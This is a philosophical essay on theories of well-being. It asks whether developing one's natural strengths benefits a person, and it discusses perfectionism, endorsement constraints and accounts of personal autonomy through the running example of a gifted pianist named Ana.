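
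### Human capacities and individual aptitudes

A "natural strength" could be a capacity that nearly all humans have, such as practical reason, or an aptitude particular to one person, such as Ana's for music. Theories that consider only the shared capacities have trouble explaining why Ana should develop her musical talent specifically.

In Robb's example, Freya, a gifted violinist, practises for half an hour a day, while her struggling friend needs two hours to reach the same standard. If the extra effort develops the friend's practical reason further, Freya might do better to struggle with mathematics, for which she has no gift.

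A perfectionist can reply that Freya should play harder music. Robb calls this ad hoc, because the theory values the exercise of human capacities, not the level of skill a person reaches. But if difficulty is what exercises practical reason, a perfectionist has a reason to give Freya difficult music, though this gives no reason to prefer it to difficult mathematics.

Dorsey doubts that species should matter to well-being at all. He imagines that Neanderthals survived and lived alongside humans, with the same intelligence and language, trading with them and forming lifelong friendships. If what is good for someone depends on their species, then what is good for a Neanderthal neighbour has a fundamentally different basis from what is good for a human one, which Dorsey finds absurd. A perfectionist could answer that the same things might turn out to be good for both, but then their shared capacities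 would explain this, rather than their species.

Defining a person's good by their species also causes problems among humans, because some people lack capacities that Hurka treats as essential. Gilabert finds it distasteful to describe them as "almost-human". He proposes to base a person's good on their own valuable capacities instead. If reasoning is valuable, for example, people who can reason should develop that capacity even if others lack it. *Individualistic Perfectionism and Human Nature*, a Mercatus Center essay from a symposium on another individualised theory, argues that such theories can answer critics who think an objective account must ignore a person's own nature and interests.

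The combined view needs the individual reading, because "develop your natural strengths" is advice about what a particular person can do well. But it also needs a standard for which aptitudes are worth developing. Ana may also be unusually good at balancing spoons, and few people would think her life goes worse if she neglects this. The shared capacities can supply part of that standard. Learning a sonata exercises memory, planning, fine movement and attention to feeling, while balancing spoons exercises much less.

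### What makes a strength natural

Ana has had lessons, so her ability may not be entirely natural. Robb defines a talent as a high potential for a skill, which a person shows by acquiring the skill quickly and easily. She compares two sprinters who run 100 metres in the same time. One has trained for long hours, changed his diet and relied heavily on his coach. The other has more potential, because he has practised much less and spent half as long in the gym. We could not tell talent from hard work by listening to a recording of Ana playing well unless we also knew how long she had taken to learn the piece.

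The psychologist Michael Howe and his colleagues argued in 1998 that natural talent does not exist, and that people excel because of teaching, practice and encouragement. One of their objections is that talent is a circular explanation. We say that a musician succeeds because she is talented, but our only evidence of her talent is her success. Robb's emphasis on the speed of learning suggests an answer. If Ana learned her first ten pieces unusually fast, we can predict that she will learn the eleventh fast too, and this prediction could be false.

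Howe and his colleagues also thought it unfair to reserve resources for children whom schools label as talented. Robb replies that this may be true but is irrelevant to whether talent exists. Allocating resources by skin colour would also be unfair, yet people do differ in skin colour. She considers the experimental evidence inconclusive. To settle the question, researchers would have to control every relevant part of talented children's upbringing, which would be unethical.

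Robb accepts that genes never act without an environment, so she does not equate potential with what is inborn. Ana may learn quickly partly because her parents sang to her. Where this capacity came from hardly matters for her well-being, since she now has it. It matters more whether she can use it on new music or was only drilled to get through one examination piece.

Robb also thinks an ability counts as a talent only if it compares well with other people's and society values it. This part of her definition is harder to combine with the word "natural". Identifying scents, for example, would be a talent in a society that prized a precise sense of smell. An objectivist should not want Ana's good to depend on whether her society values piano playing. The combined view can keep Robb's idea of potential and drop the requirement that society value the ability.

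### Harmful talents

Robb challenges Hurka's claim that developing one's talents is morally good by citing cases such as a talent for burglary. Hurka could answer that people have a duty to promote everyone's development, and that a burglar sets back the development of his victims. Robb doubts that this covers every case, because a lie, for instance, can harm someone without hindering the development of any of their capacities.

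The objection is weaker against perfectionism about well-being, since something can be good for a burglar and still be wrong. Many harmful talents also have other uses. A burglar may have steady hands, patience and a feel for mechanisms. If these are his strengths, he can develop them by becoming a locksmith instead.

Redescription may not always work. Von Kriegstein suspects that if discriminating against outsiders turned out to be a central human capacity, most people would give up the perfectionist principle before accepting that such discrimination was valuable in itself. Gilabert avoids this problem by counting only valuable capacities. Gewirth avoids it by building morality into capacity-fulfilment, but Gheaus thinks this takes him too far from what people ordinarily mean by self-fulfilment. Building morality in also makes it hard to describe someone who benefits from doing wrong. A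 simpler position is that harmful talents can contribute to a person's well-being, but morality limits how anyone may use them.

### When a person has several talents

Robb describes Mandy, who has talents for creative writing, tennis and memorising long sequences of numbers. She has led a balanced life, but now has the time or money to develop only one of the three. Which would be best for her?

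A perfectionist would compare how far each talent develops Mandy's human capacities. Memorising numbers would probably rank last, because it uses fewer complex abilities and leaves less room for improvement. Tennis might rank above writing if she is slightly better at it, or writing might rank higher because it makes more use of theoretical reason. Robb points out that the answer depends on facts about Mandy's talents. It also depends on how much a gain in physical skill is worth compared with a gain in reasoning. No version of the theory provides a common unit for the two, and advice to balance them does not help if Mandy can choose only one talent.

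Robb mainly objects that most people would start by asking which talent Mandy wants to develop, or which suits her personality and values. A perfectionist can treat her preference as evidence of which talent she would develop most, since if she loves writing, she will probably practise it more and get further. But if she is so conscientious that she would work equally hard at any talent, her love of writing doesn't predict her progress, and a pure perfectionist has no reason to count it. Robb answers this problem with her endorsement condition, while Haybron's theory takes Mandy's emotional nature into account without requiring her to judge anything.

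### Does human nature explain the list of goods?

Perfectionism explains the list of goods only if human nature alone determines the right list. Humans have sex in every season, farm and start fires, and none of these seems good for a person who doesn't care about it. Hurka responds by counting only essential capacities, but Gilabert notes that humans also have an essential capacity to block other people's view of the sun.

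A narrower account of human nature tends to leave out things that seem good. Dorsey's example is Bertie Wooster, P. G. Wodehouse's idle gentleman, who escapes his aunt's angry telegrams by spending an afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon is good for him, although he exercises no capacity that perfectionists usually prize. Gwen Bradford's *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016) defends perfectionism against this kind of objection. On her view, as Dorsey reports it, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain are themselves fundamental to human nature, so Bertie flourishes by enjoying himself. Dorsey replies that having sex without regard to season is just as characteristic of humans, so Bradford's reasoning would also imply that someone interested in sex only in winter is missing part of their good. Perfectionists therefore need an account of human nature that excludes such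 traits but includes pleasures like Bertie's. Dorsey does not claim that this is impossible, but there is no agreed way to do it.

Von Kriegstein argues that the theory fails even with knowledge and achievement, which should be its easiest cases. Two equally able women submit equally strong applications to the same university in successive years. One gets in, but the other does not because the university gave more places to rowing recruits in her year. Only one has achieved something, though both exercised their capacities equally well. Knowledge has the same problem. A scientist who reasons perfectly from misleading evidence ends up with a false belief, though she has used her reason as well as a luckier colleague who reaches the truth.

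George Sher answers that many capacities have a built-in goal. The goal of reasoning is truth, so exercising it successfully means reaching the truth. Von Kriegstein accepts that reasoning has this goal, but points out that a person can reach the truth by luck, without having knowledge. He also denies that someone who reaches a goal has always pursued it better than someone who doesn't, as in the case of the two applicants. A perfectionist could instead accept that competent failure is as valuable as achievement, but few people believe this.

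Perfectionists can fix each of these problems by adjusting which capacities count or what it means to exercise them, but doing so relies on a ready-made list in the way von Kriegstein criticises. The criticism doesn't show that perfectionism is false. Someone already convinced that developing human capacities is good can reasonably refine the details, but someone undecided needs a direct argument for the principle.

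Gilabert thinks the adjustment is harmless if we distinguish evidence from explanation. Our judgements about good lives are evidence of which capacities matter, and the capacities explain why those lives are good. A doctor reasons in the same way when she uses symptoms to identify the disease that causes them. This answers the charge of circularity, but the theory then explains less. Gilabert calls a capacity valuable partly because its owner would be worse off without it, and a theory of well-being is supposed to explain what makes people better or worse off.

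Hedonists and desire theorists say what is good for people, but they do not explain why it is good for them. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that perfectionism should supply that explanation, and that it is compatible with its supposed rivals. On this reading, Bertie's pleasure is no longer an objection to perfectionism. But we can also no longer use perfectionism alone to decide whether Ana should play the piano, because that depends on which of the other theories it is explaining.

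### Human beings as valuers

Dorsey keeps the principle that a creature's good is to flourish as what it is, but gives a different account of what people are. He is a human being, but he is also a philosopher, an omnivore and a fan of the Kansas City Royals. Perfectionists need to say why being human, of all these categories, determines his good. Some followers of the philosopher T. H. Green choose the category of responsible agent, someone who can step back from their desires and act on reasons. Dorsey thinks this category explains moral responsibility better than it explains what is good for someone.

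Dorsey proposes the category of valuer. People flourish as valuers when the things they value for their own sake come about, as long as their values are coherent and meet any standards there are for what deserves to be valued. On this view, farming is good only for people who value it, and Bertie's afternoon is good for Bertie. Dorsey argues that the category is not arbitrary, because we already expect some connection between what is good for a person and what that person cares about. He still counts the theory as objective, because flourishing as a valuer is good for people whether or not they value that flourishing.

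This is a good answer to the objections, but it largely gives up on natural strengths. Dorsey imagines someone who values hearing a Beethoven symphony and doesn't mind how. It makes no difference to his well-being whether he goes to the concert or his wife puts on the record for him. On this view, developing a capacity benefits a person only if they value developing it. Anyone who thinks a wasted gift is a loss in itself, even to someone who never cared about it, needs a more traditional form of perfectionism and has to accept its difficulties.

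### What the account implies for Ana

We can set aside for now what Ana thinks of her evenings. If she has a real aptitude for music, the three evenings at the piano benefited her in a way that the seven on the feed did not. How much they benefited her depends on what she played. An evening of stumbling through a new fugue probably developed her ability more than an evening of pieces she has known for years, but a count of evenings does not distinguish them.

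The account doesn't imply that she should play on all ten evenings. Hurka and Kraut both want people to develop a range of capacities, so an evening with friends or a long walk could be better for her than a fourth evening at the piano. Some evenings on the feed may also have been good for her, as Bertie's afternoon was for him, though a strict perfectionist will struggle to explain why. If she is as gifted at languages as at music, she also has Mandy's problem.

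To apply the account, we would have to find out how quickly Ana learns unfamiliar music and how much help she needs, perhaps by asking a teacher or running a trial for a few weeks. On Haybron's theory, we would also need to know about her temperament. If serious practice leaves her tense and low for days, a life built around the piano may not fulfil her nature, however talented she is. To apply Dorsey's theory, we would need to know what she values.

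Hurka's account already gives an answer, and it would stay the same if Ana came to dread the piano. Kraut would disagree, because he requires that she enjoy playing. Neither requires her to judge that playing is worth a place in her life.

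## Why the person's own endorsement may be required, and the case against requiring it

Suppose Ana does come to dread the piano, and decides after careful thought that she no longer wants it in her life. She is still as gifted, so on Hurka's account an evening of playing would be worth as much as before. People who find this hard to believe often add the condition that developing a strength benefits someone only if that person endorses doing so.

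### The miserable philosopher

Robb takes her main example from the philosopher Wayne Sumner. A talented man has built a career in philosophy without neglecting the rest of his development, but he is now miserable and dreads doing more philosophy. He has thought about what he values and, not out of laziness, would rather have an easygoing life that leaves much of his talent unused. A perfectionist has to say that leaving philosophy would make his life go worse, and Robb doubts that we would want to accept this.

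His misery complicates the example, though, because anyone who thinks suffering is bad for people can advise him to leave without mentioning endorsement. The suffering may outweigh whatever good the philosophy does him. A clearer example would be a philosopher who is cheerful enough at work but convinced, on reflection, that philosophy is not worth his time. Robb's position implies that the work still does nothing for his well-being, since she thinks his lack of endorsement matters more than his mood. People will probably disagree more about this case than about the miserable philosopher, so the endorsement condition needs an argument as well as an example.

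### Railton's argument and Dworkin's

In 1986, Peter Railton gave one argument for requiring endorsement, which Alwood (2023) quotes in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*. Railton wrote that whatever is intrinsically good for someone must connect with what they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. He thought a theory without that link would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers now call the link resonance.

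On Railton's theory, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they vividly understood their situation and reasoned without error, even if it doesn't attract them now. So philosophy might still be good for the miserable philosopher if a better-informed version of him would want him to want it.

Dworkin holds that a life has integrity when someone lives it by the ethical convictions they actually have. In a passage Robb quotes, he says that if others push us into lives we regret or fail to endorse, "they intrude on the integrity of our lives". Will Kymlicka makes a similar claim, quoted in Sládeček's *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (2021): "My life only goes better if I am leading it from the inside". Both conclude that a government that overrides people's convictions in order to improve their lives will defeat its own purpose.

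Robb applies the idea to talents by asking what developing one demands. A gifted swimmer has to get up early, change her diet and give up activities that would slow her down. A successful actor may have to live with fame, which has little to do with acting but currently comes with it. Robb requires that the person endorse these demands, or that they would endorse them in good conditions for deciding, as part of what matters most deeply to them or at least as compatible with it. Passing wishes don't count, so a devoted parent who longs for one night without the children still endorses being a parent. For Ana, the condition means accepting the scales and the evenings away from friends as well as liking music.

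Robb words her condition as "if and only if", but she explains that it is only necessary. The condition applies to activities that already have some value, and endorsing a worthless activity does not make it good for anyone.

### Four ways to combine value and endorsement

Theories differ over how much endorsement matters. Let *s* be the objective value of an activity and *e* be how far the person endorses it, each from 0 to 1. Suppose an evening of Ana's piano playing has an *s* of 0.8, and *e* is 0.9 when she chooses to play but 0.1 when someone forces her to. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative.

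On the simplest theory, the benefit depends on *s* alone. John Finnis holds that taking part in a basic good is worth something even when, in words Alwood quotes, it is "emotionally dry, subjectively unsatisfying". On a second theory, *s* counts in full once endorsement passes a threshold, here 0.5, and not at all below it. A third multiplies *s* by endorsement, so half-hearted endorsement brings half the benefit. On the fourth, endorsement adds to the value the activity already has.

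| Structure | Ana chooses to play (*e* = 0.9) | Someone forces her (*e* = 0.1) | Views it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | Hurka, Finnis |
| *s* only if *e* is at least 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | Dworkin, Robb |
| *s* × *e* | 0.72 | 0.08 | Adams and Kraut, if *e* measures enjoyment |
| *s* × (1 + *e*) | 1.52 | 0.88 | Kymlicka, as Hurka reads him |

None of these writers gives a formula, and the formulas used here fit Adams and Kraut least well, because they require enjoyment but do not say that the benefit rises in proportion to it. Values in the last row can be as high as 2, so they can be compared only with each other.

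The choice of structure matters most when someone could push Ana towards the better activity. Suppose that, left alone, she would spend the evening sketching. She has little gift for it but endorses it wholeheartedly, so its *s* is 0.3 and its *e* is 0.9. On the threshold view, sketching brings her 0.3 and forced piano brings nothing. Multiplying *s* by *e* gives 0.27 for sketching and 0.08 for forced piano, so sketching still wins. But if endorsement only adds to an existing value, forced piano wins by 0.88 to 0.57, and if *s* alone counts, it wins by 0.8 to 0.3.

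Sládeček reports that Hurka, arguing against Kymlicka, distinguishes the strong claim that an activity is worthless without endorsement from the weak claim that endorsement makes it substantially better. The weak claim is more plausible, and Hurka thinks it is the one Kymlicka is really making. But under the weak claim, an unendorsed activity can still be worth more than an endorsed one, so it doesn't follow that a government must fail when it overrides people's convictions.

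Hurka calls the strong claim absurd. Franz Kafka did not want some of his work published because he was dissatisfied with it, but the work is still extraordinary. This is a good objection if the claim is about value in general, which is Hurka's subject, but a weaker one if the claim is about well-being. Someone defending the strong claim about well-being can agree that Kafka's novels are great, and only has to deny that writing them was good for him.

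All four structures are meant for activities with positive value. If we applied the threshold to harms, a broken wrist would not be bad for Ana, because she doesn't endorse having one. Dworkin's claim avoids this result because it concerns only what improves a life. His followers then have to explain why people's convictions can stop a good from benefiting them but not a harm from hurting them.

### When people are mistaken

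People can endorse the wrong things. Wilkinson makes this objection in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), and Robb discusses his example of a churchgoer who raises money for a preacher he admires. The preacher believes none of what he preaches and spends the money on himself. The churchgoer endorses his own devotion, but it isn't good for him. Robb can accept this verdict because on her view endorsement is necessary but not sufficient, so it cannot give value to a pursuit that has none.

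The opposite mistake is a bigger problem for the constraint. Suppose a jealous teacher falsely tells Ana that her hands are too small for her to improve, so she stops endorsing her piano playing. On a strict reading of the constraint, playing stops benefiting her when she believes the lie. Robb's phrase "or would endorse" avoids this result, because Ana would endorse playing if she knew the truth. But it also means playing can benefit Ana while she rejects it, which the constraint was supposed to rule out.

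Wilkinson argues that when people make certain serious mistakes, either the constraint gives verdicts that are impossible to believe, or it covers so few cases that it permits paternalism Dworkin hoped to exclude. Correcting Ana's belief about her hands is not interference, but someone who makes her play before correcting it could claim that she would agree if she were informed.

The more an imagined Ana knows, the less she may resemble the real Ana. Lauinger's *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* (2013) describes an open and trusting man whose wife has been having an affair with his best friend for years. A fully informed version of him would know about the affair, and might become so guarded that what he wants no longer suits the trusting man. Robb therefore requires only ordinary good conditions, such as paying attention and not overlooking information that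 is easy to get, and she stops idealising where the person's deepest commitments would change. She admits that this limit is hard to locate. The same conditions help determine whether an endorsement is autonomous.

Wilkinson also doubts that integrity supports Dworkin's conclusion. In the ordinary sense of the word, other people's actions don't directly compromise someone's integrity. If Ana's parents made her play, she could keep her integrity by playing under protest. Dworkin himself thinks that a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion against his own religious convictions is entitled to it because he has a right to choose. A doctor who cared only about the man's integrity might refuse. Protecting integrity and respecting choices are therefore different aims, and an argument for the first doesn't automatically support the second.

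Richard Arneson's criticism of Dworkin is more practical. According to Sládeček, Arneson and Hurka both argue that mild coercion, or removing trivial and worthless options, can lead people to more valuable lives. For example, pupils who would never have picked up Shakespeare may come to value him after reading him at school. Sládeček objects that the argument ignores the difference between pressure from family or friends and coercion by the state, which are not equally legitimate. That may be a good reason to limit what governments do, but it doesn't settle whether the pupils benefited. A defender of the constraint can reply more directly that these pupils end up endorsing what they read. It is harder to say whether someone benefits if they are made to read Shakespeare for years and never see the point.

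### When people change their minds

Suppose Ana plays with full endorsement from the age of twenty to the age of sixty, then decides in the last week of her life that it was all a waste. Wilkinson argues that no interpretation of the constraint handles such changes of mind sensibly. Either her last judgement counts and one week cancels forty years of benefit, or her earlier judgement counts and the constraint relies on someone who had not yet lived the life she was judging. Robb says he thinks judgements made afterwards are the most plausible candidates, because they draw on experience. But experience does not guarantee good judgement, and Wilkinson mentions Parfit's example of poets who become worse critics of their own work over time.

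Robb answers that no stage of life has special authority. People can learn what an activity would be like from similar experiences, from experts and from those who know them well, so they can judge it properly before they begin. The authority of their judgement depends on whether they make it in good conditions, and they may rightly endorse something at one time and reject it at another. On this view, Ana's forty years keep their value, but another year would have added none if her new judgement is sound.

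This answers the deathbed case, but children are a harder one. Suppose Ana's parents made her practise when she was eight, and at twenty she is glad they did. Robb counts what a child would endorse if she were able to decide well. That test is hard to apply to an eight-year-old, because giving her an adult's judgement may change the commitments that Robb wants to hold fixed. A simpler answer is that the early lessons were useful but not good in themselves. They gave Ana a skill that began to benefit her directly when she came to endorse using it.

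### Alienation in every theory

Alwood questions whether any theory can guarantee that a person's good will never be alien to them. He points out that "resonance" covers several claims: that a good must fit the person, that it must not alienate them, that it must not leave them emotionally cold, or that it must depend on their authority to decide what is good. He sets the last claim aside because it assumes what objectivists deny. The claim about fit seems plausible, but it is too metaphorical to count against objectivism.

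Alwood gives a counterexample to support the second claim. John believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. He also has ordinary desires, which are often satisfied. According to a desire theory, each satisfied desire makes him better off, but John sincerely denies it every time, and his emotions may follow his beliefs. He is therefore alienated from his own good even on a theory that defines his good entirely by his desires. Alwood concludes that every theory has to allow substantial alienation. Desire theorists can reply that John is not completely alienated, since he does want these things, but hedonists can say the same about someone who feels an unwelcome pleasure.

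The argument succeeds against anyone who treats alienation as a decisive objection to objectivism, but it is weaker against Robb's condition. John misjudges whether getting what he wants benefits him, whereas the miserable philosopher rejects philosophy itself. Ana could make John's mistake. If she endorsed the piano but believed that only pleasure could benefit her, she would deny that a dull evening of scales did her any good. Her theory of well-being would be false, but she would not be alienated from the piano.

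Alwood prefers the claim about emotional coldness, which he turns into a requirement that the person have some positive feeling about the good. This would replace endorsement with something closer to what Adams and Kraut ask for. It would also mean that if Ana's evening of scales was joyless throughout, it was not good for her in itself, however firmly she endorsed it on Sunday. Robb can count that evening as a direct benefit. This is an advantage of her view for anyone who thinks difficult training is part of a good life and not just something a person must endure to get one.

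### Missing desires

If a good benefits people only when they want or endorse it, someone who doesn't care about their health gains nothing by being healthy. David Brink raised this objection against theories based on informed desire. He argued that a simple, one-dimensional life without challenge or growth is bad for a person with normal abilities, even if they aspire to it after ideal deliberation. Lauinger considers the same objection to hybrid theories and gives a two-part reply.

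The first part is that people almost never lack these desires. If someone goes to a museum for the paintings and to the mountains for the view, the best explanation of both trips is a standing desire to experience beauty, which he may never consciously notice. Lauinger thinks that people have similar built-in desires for friendship, health, knowledge and accomplishment. When someone seems to lack one, there is usually another explanation. An extreme introvert may want friends but fear being hurt, or be unwilling to disrupt her routines. A severely depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but expect to fail.

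The second part concerns the rare people who do lack one of the desires. Lauinger's example is some severely autistic people who, he believes, have no appreciable desire for friendship and no capacity for it. He argues that nobody can benefit from a good they cannot take part in, so friendship is not part of these people's well-being. The principle is reasonable but risky to apply, because observers can mistake difficulty with friendship for indifference to it. Lauinger himself quotes the autistic writer Donna Williams, who told her doctor that she wanted real friendships but could not get past the first step.

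His reply works well for broad goods, but natural strengths are more specific, and nobody has a built-in desire to play the piano. Lauinger's theory allows for this because it requires only that a person desire the general good that an activity provides. A song Ana has never heard of can benefit her if she wants to experience beauty. But by the same reasoning, an evening at the piano that someone forces on her can also benefit her, as long as she still wants accomplishment or beauty in general, so the 0 in the table would become 0.8.

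The miserable philosopher presumably still wants knowledge, so Lauinger's theory implies that philosophy would still be good for him, which is the verdict Robb introduced the condition to avoid. A hybrid theorist can require a favourable attitude to the general good, which nearly everyone has, or endorsement of the particular pursuit, which people often lack. Requiring only the general attitude answers Brink's objection but probably still counts philosophy as good for the philosopher, while requiring endorsement of the pursuit avoids that verdict but means accepting that some people miss nothing by neglecting their gifts.

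### Letting either half count alone

On more permissive hybrid theories, an objective good can benefit someone who has no favourable attitude to it, and getting what one likes can be beneficial even if it has no objective value. All four formulas assign no value to an activity whose *s* is zero, so they imply that Bertie Wooster gained nothing from throwing cards into a hat. Adding the two quantities instead gives Bertie the full value of his liking, and gives Ana 1.7 for the evening she chose and 0.9 for the one she was made to spend at the piano.

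One argument for the permissive view compares two unendorsed activities. Suppose a girl's parents are going to fill her afternoons with something she will never care about. It seems better for her if they choose music lessons over sorting paperclips, even if she enjoys the lessons no more. If unendorsed activities were all worthless, she would have no self-interested reason to prefer the music. A defender of the constraint could reply that the lessons are better only because she might come to like them or find the skill useful, but they still seem better when we rule out both possibilities.

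Another argument is that alienation shouldn't matter only in deciding whether something is a benefit at all. If it would alienate Ana to hear that something she cares nothing about is good for her, it should also alienate her to hear that what she cares about less is better for her than what she cares about more. But anyone who gives objective value real weight must sometimes make the second claim, as when people love a trivial pursuit more than a friendship. A hybrid theorist who accepts the alienation in that case needs a special reason to reject the first claim because it alienates. One possible reason is that ranking someone's concerns in a different order from theirs is really different from counting something that isn't among their concerns at all.

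Endorsement still matters a good deal on the permissive view. Friendship probably requires that the friends enjoy each other's company. People also put more into activities they believe in, and so get more out of them. Where two goods are roughly equal, the person's preference can decide which is better for them, so if Ana is as gifted at languages as at music, she should follow her own inclination. And a life full of objective goods may still not be a good life if the person suffers badly enough. These points explain much of the appeal of Railton's and Dworkin's arguments, and they count against a strict threshold. People still disagree about the cheerful philosopher. On the permissive view, his work does him some good, though perhaps less than another life would.

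### From endorsement to freedom

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that if endorsement is necessary, a hybrid theory gives us a reason to value freedom, because people are less likely to endorse what others force them to do. She counts people as forced when they do something because every alternative is unacceptable, for example because refusing would bring severe punishment. People choose freely when they can also decline, so a society that cares about well-being should give them a range of valuable things to do and leave them free not to do them.

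In the illustration, force lowered *e* from 0.9 to 0.1. Ana therefore loses the whole benefit on the threshold view, and eight-ninths of it if we multiply by *e*. Olsaretti's argument depends on force lowering endorsement in this way, and whether it does is an empirical question. Her critics point out that people usually still endorse being well fed even if someone forces them to eat, and she discusses such exceptions herself. Her claim is more plausible for pursuits that people take up for their own reasons, like music, than for basic needs.

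The argument about threats may also apply to removing options altogether. If a government made it impossible to smoke, some people might find smoking more attractive and resent the healthy life they were left with. That would be a reason to leave people free to do even what is bad for them. Because it is hard to predict which lost options will weaken whose endorsement, this reason applies to options in general, not only to valuable ones. A serious enough danger to health could still outweigh it.

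A sharper objection is that endorsement seems to depend on whether people believe they are free. Suppose Ana's flatmate secretly disables the feed on evenings when Ana was going to play the piano anyway. Ana notices nothing and endorses her playing as much as before. If endorsement were all that mattered, an illusion of freedom would be as good as actual freedom. One partial answer is that Ana may find out, and may then resent the piano evenings too. Another is that the combined view requires informed endorsement, and knowing what her flatmate has done could change Ana's mind.

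### The nearest statements of the combined view

Robb's amended perfectionism is still the closest, because it specifies what the person must endorse and under what conditions. Anyone who accepts the amendment still has to answer her doubt about why talents should matter more than other abilities.

Lauinger is more sympathetic to the objective half. In his notes he says he is inclined to treat basic goods such as accomplishment and friendship as perfectionist goods, though his paper leaves the question open. The other half of his theory is desire, which people can have without being aware of it, so the theory does not require them to have judged anything.

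Theories of self-realisation can approach the combined view from the subjective side. One such theory holds that a person's well-being consists in realising the values they hold autonomously, and that people also have a good as persons, which includes developing the capacities for thought, feeling and choice that make someone a person. This can explain why losing the ability to run her own life would be bad for Ana even if she stopped minding. But no one needs an ear for music to be a person, so whether Ana's matters to her well-being would depend on whether she values it.

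## What makes an endorsement autonomous

Ana's endorsement of the piano matters only if it is her own. If her parents had drilled her into admiring pianists, or a hypnotist had planted the admiration last week, she would report it on Sunday just as sincerely. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a long disagreement about why. Each explanation gives a different test of whether an endorsement is autonomous.

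A test of autonomy should not be so strict that almost no endorsement passes, because an observer would then have almost nothing to learn from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Autonomy can also vary within one person. For example, a smoker may run her own life and still be unable to control her smoking. Here we need to judge only whether Ana's endorsement of piano playing is her own.

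### Second-order desires

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Ana wants both to watch the feed and to play the piano, and she may also want her desire to play the piano to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. On his account, an action is fully a person's own when they act on a desire that they want to act on and wholeheartedly identify with.

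This account covers the unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing that his craving would not move him. However strong the craving is, it does not count as his autonomous endorsement of the drug. Ana may be in a milder version of his position on the evenings when she gives in to the feed. But an addict who is content with his craving counts as autonomous even if he could not resist it.

Frankfurt's test does worse with a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. When she does, she counts them as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Andrea Westlund's observation that this woman seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so Frankfurt has to call it autonomous. Many philosophers find that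 hard to accept. The same problem arises if a hypnotist gives someone both a love of the piano and a wish to be moved by that love.

The hypnotist example also raises a regress. If Ana's desire for the piano is hers because she wants to have it, we can ask whether that second desire is hers, since the same upbringing may have produced both. The same question applies to a third-order desire. Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance when the motive moves them. This stops the regress because satisfaction is an absence of conflict, not another desire that needs approval. But a skilled hypnotist would also leave Ana feeling no restlessness, so satisfaction doesn't show that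 the desire is her own.

Reflection may also be a poor guide to what someone cares about. People rationalise. Sarah Buss also argues that acting on a whim can express a person's deepest commitments better than acting after self-examination. If Ana goes to the piano without thinking whenever she is upset, that habit may be better evidence of what she cares about than her Sunday review.

### How the endorsement arose

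John Christman's answer to the hypnotist is to look at the desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman had proposed two years earlier in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Applied to Ana's desire to play, they are:

- She did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had attended to how it was developing.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
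- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mele noticed that the last condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended the account from desires to values and character traits, so it can cover endorsements too. By 2009, he was asking whether a person who reflected critically on a desire's history would feel alienated from the desire, either by judging it negatively or reacting against it emotionally.

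If Ana learned that a hypnotist had planted her love of the piano, she would probably reject it. If the hypnotist had also removed her ability to object, the condition about inhibited reflection would rule it out as autonomous. The 2009 version also handles ordinary upbringings sensibly. Ana might discover that her parents paid for lessons mainly to impress the neighbours, resent their motives, and still want to play. Her desire still counts as autonomous because she doesn't reject it, and the 2009 version doesn't require her to approve of everything that led to it.

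Paul Benson's counterexample is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her courses and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Benson argues that she learned these standards of appearance so thoroughly that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself learn them. She therefore passes Christman's original test, although her concern with her looks seems to come more from the fashion industry than from her.

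Christman could answer that such an upbringing inhibits self-reflection. He would then need to say, without relying on a prior idea of autonomy, which influences do that. A strict music school and a cult both narrow what people think about. Most people would say that only the cult takes over its members' judgement, but they may be relying on the distinction that the test was supposed to explain.

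### Competence and responsiveness to reasons

Perhaps the student lacks an ability. Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, and thinks that upbringing can damage them. Other philosophers ask whether a person can evaluate their motives against everything else they believe and change course accordingly. Someone could do this well while holding many false beliefs. Susan Wolf also requires the ability to recognise the reasons there really are, including moral ones.

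Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values. He endorses his cruelty on reflection and has the desires he wants to have. Wolf holds that he is neither free nor responsible, because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong. Frankfurt's account cannot support this conclusion as hers does, but one could also say that JoJo's cruelty is his own and that his childhood merely excuses him.

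The objection to her requirement uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. We would still call him the author of the killing even if he had been too jealous or hot-tempered to respond to the evidence of Desdemona's innocence. Whether the act was his matters for holding him responsible, but to decide whether his endorsement is a guide to his own good, we also need to know whether he understood what he was endorsing, and he did not.

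Some accounts go further and judge autonomy by the values a person ends up with. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes an approach on which values that are clearly detrimental to someone's fulfilment indicate a lack of autonomy. Anyone who combines objectivism with an endorsement condition should avoid this approach. Suppose Ana considers her talent and decides against the piano. If neglecting a talent is itself a sign that her decision isn't autonomous, then her refusal can never count against the perfectionist's advice, and the endorsement condition has no effect. Wolf's version is safer because it judges autonomy by the ability to recognise good reasons, and people with that ability can still choose badly.

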